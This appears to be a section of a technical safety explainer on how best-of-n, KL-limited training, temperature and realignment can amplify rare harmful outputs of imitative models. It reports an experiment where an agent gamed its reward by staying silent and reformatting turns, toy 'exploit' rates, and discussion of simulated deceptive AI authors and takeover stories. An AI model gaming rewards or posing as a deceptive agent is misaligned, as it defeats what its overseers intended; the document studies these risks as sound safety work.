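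Δ is small if the event and the reward are both simple to describe. With Δ = 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a million, even if no person would ever behave that way. An agent can then adopt the new behavior with a one-time increase of about 14 nats in KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind holds for any amount of training data. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

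The argument is weaker against best-of-n, which can make such a behavior at most n times as likely. But the argument also shows that the base distribution can give harmful behavior some probability even if the humans being imitated never cause harm. If a harmful behavior took only 10 extra bits to describe, the imitator could give it a probability of about one in 1,000, and best-of-16 could raise that to at most 1.6%.

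Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's reply as more positive. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating model scored this as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, because Mixtral readily continues a pattern once it has started. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original Mixtral's transcripts in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents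 and 89% with the 20-nat agents.

If an agent with a budget of 10 nats always behaves in a certain way, the base model must give that behavior a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so they infer that the agent is further from people than from Mixtral. They acknowledge that Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator and that, unlike in the theory, silence wasn't simple by virtue of maximizing reward. The experiment still supports the claim that optimization amplifies simple behavior that is unlike the demonstrations.

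The power distribution can amplify such behaviors too, because silence or a repeated phrase has essentially one wording.

In the comments on a forum post about the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader doubts that imitation is more limited than reward, arguing that an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replies that rewards extend further, because we can recognize a win at chess or a cure for malaria even if we would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Best-of-n can return such steps only if they appear in the base distribution's samples.

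### An imitator that errs on the low side

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base distribution, the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, an earlier paper by Cohen and others. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three such hypotheses assign an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.001, the imitator gives it 0.001. The resulting probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

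As long as the true description of human behavior is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. With suitable settings, this holds at all times with high probability. Combining this with the cap of n gives

probability under best-of-n ≤ n × p(x) ≤ n × human probability of x.

If asking for help has zero cost, the expected hidden cost is at most n times the human cost, and the bound no longer includes δ. An action that people never take has zero probability.

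Nobody has an efficient way to compute this imitator, and it may ask for help often when it has seen little data, though the earlier paper proves that the requests become rare over time. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a more practical method that uses k models. The method draws an output from one model at random, and is less likely to accept it if the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it are far below the average for all k. If the method accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it abstains. The paper proves that the method's risk is competitive with that of the safest s models. Where catastrophes are possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a group of models unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

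### Unlikely characters

A model trained on human text can write as many different people, so the author it simulates may also be a source of harm. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers asking such a model for the work of a good and extremely capable biologist. A single draw might come from a capable person whose invention has harmful side effects, or from someone who wrongly believes they are good. With many draws, the best output might come from a biologist more brilliant than any likely to exist, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be one.

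The cap limits how much selection can increase this risk, but the prompt can change the base distribution before selection begins. If a developer asks for a result far beyond human ability, there may be few plausible human authors, and the model may assign much more probability to text written by an AI. A low rate of harm on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the rate will be low on prompts like this.

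One reply to Jermyn makes a similar point: the commenter expects the statistical downside of selection to matter little compared with weaknesses in a training distribution that was never safe. Another reply proposes training the model on its own outputs, so that the ordinary good research it produces gradually improves. Jermyn finds this only slightly reassuring, because there may be a continuous path from an average person to a dangerous AI. The caps also multiply across rounds of training. If each round perfectly copied the results of best-of-16, four rounds would allow a ratio of up to 65,536 relative to the original model.

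Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a good imitator is very unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be easy to tell apart from a person. They also consider a model that continues a story about a superintelligent AI. A human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of the author would describe a takeover without giving a workable plan.

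This is a reasonable reply to the most extreme version of Jermyn's worry. It is compatible with the argument about KL-limited agents, because an optimizer can search for and find a behavior that is very rare in an imitator's samples. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also argues that training a predictor doesn't make dangerous predictors more likely. Its bound includes a constant that the paper argues, but doesn't prove, is small. Neither the reply nor the paper rules out lesser harms that people do cause, such as giving bad medical advice, and that a good imitator would reproduce.

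### Choosing once or at every step

The cap of n applies to a single choice among complete outputs, so choosing the best of 4 whole plans has a cap of 4. If a system instead chooses the best of 4 options at each of 20 steps, the cap of 4 applies to each step. The ratios multiply across steps, so the only general limit for the whole plan is 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

Suppose each step has two equally likely options, and a plan does harm only if it takes the higher-scoring option at all 20 steps. The base distribution produces that plan about once in a million times. Best-of-4 on whole plans returns it at most four times in a million. Best-of-4 at each step picks the higher-scoring option unless all four draws give the other one, which happens 1/16 of the time. It therefore picks the higher-scoring option with probability 15/16 at each step and produces the harmful plan with probability 27.5%.

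Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe the same multiplication in fields from chemistry to climate science. They show that if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the average squared ratio also grows exponentially with the number of steps. For best-of-4 with individually improbable options, the average squared ratio is 16/7 (about 2.3) for one step and about 15 million for 20 steps. The earlier bound on average error uses the square root of this number, so it rises from 1.5ε to about 3,900ε, where ε is now the root-mean-square error over whole plans.

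Harm doesn't always compound in this way. If each step causes its own harm, and earlier choices don't affect the harm or options at later steps, then using best-of-n at every step causes at most n times the total expected harm of the base distribution, regardless of the number of steps. A program that answers 1,000 unrelated questions with best-of-16 meets these conditions. If the base model's expected harm over the 1,000 answers is 0.01 units, best-of-16's is at most 0.16. A long plan is more dangerous because several steps that look harmless can do harm together.

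A total cap of about 16 over 20 dependent steps allows a cap of only about 1.15 per step. This leaves little room for optimization: for example, the system could draw a single option at most steps and use best-of-2 at a random 15% of them. Selecting among whole plans uses the same total cap much more effectively, if the score works on complete plans.

### Candidates drawn at another temperature

Developers often draw the candidates for best-of-n at a temperature other than 1. The two probability ratios then multiply. Writing p_T for the distribution at temperature T, the probability of an output x under best-of-n is at most

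n × p_T(x) = n × [p_T(x)/p(x)] × p(x).

The cap of n is therefore relative to the tempered distribution, and the condition on total harm applies to that distribution too. The ratio in brackets may have no useful limit.

In the running example, the power distribution at α = 1.25 raises the expected hidden cost from 0.011 to 0.093. The bound for best-of-16 is sixteen times that, or 1.49, which is above the maximum possible cost and so guarantees nothing. If the harmful answers have the highest scores, best-of-16 returns a harmful answer 79% of the time with candidates from the power distribution, compared with 16% with candidates from the base distribution. A score that ranks the stock answer last would nearly eliminate it and leave a total rate of harm of about 1.5%, but that protection comes from the score rather than the cap.

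Temperatures above 1 give more varied candidates but make very improbable outputs more common. A developer who measured harm at temperature 1 would need to measure it again at the temperature used to draw the candidates, whether that is higher or lower.

### Models that have already learned from a reward

If developers have trained a model on a reward, lowering its temperature strengthens the optimization of that reward.

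As described earlier, the optimum of training with a KL penalty of strength γ is

π(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/γ) / Z,

where p is the original model and r(y) is the reward. Raising π(y) to the power α gives

π(y)^α ∝ p(y)^α × e^(α × r(y)/γ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The reward's strength rises from 1/γ to α/γ. At α = 2, this has the same effect on the reward term as training with half the KL penalty. The original likelihoods also become sharper, so the result combines two kinds of optimization.

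Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to change only the reward's strength. Their method takes the ratio between the trained and original models, raises it to a power λ, and applies it to the original:

p(y) × [π(y)/p(y)]^λ ∝ p(y) × e^(λ × r(y)/γ).

Setting λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the trained one. In practice, Liu and colleagues use a token-by-token approximation that combines the two models' scores for each possible next token. Running both models doubles the time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the combination.

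For the running example, suppose developers train the model on a reward that is 1 for exploits and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.36.

| Distribution | Stock answer | Exploits | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 0.1% | 0.011 |
| Trained model | 0.99% | 1.58% | 0.026 |
| Trained model, reward strength doubled (λ = 2) | 0.80% | 20.6% | 0.214 |
| Trained model, power distribution at α = 2 | 98.8% | 0.26% | 0.990 |

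In the last row, the sharper original likelihoods give the stock answer so much probability that they hide the effect on the exploits. Without the stock answer, exploits would make up 0.1% of the original model's answers, 1.6% of the trained model's, and 21% of the power distribution's. The developers could remove a common misconception and then find that lowering the temperature makes reward exploits more frequent.

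A stronger reward can also reduce harm if the reward is a good one. Liu and colleagues asked a model how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model gave instructions, and at λ = 1 it advised against making one. At λ = 10 it still advised against it, but the text began to lose coherence.

Best-of-n sampling from a trained model makes any output at most n times as likely as it is under that model. Relative to the original model, if the rewards span a range of R, the ratio can be up to n × e^(R/γ), which is about 257 for n = 16, R = 1 and γ = 0.36. A low rate of harm in the original model therefore isn't enough to justify using best-of-16 on the trained one.
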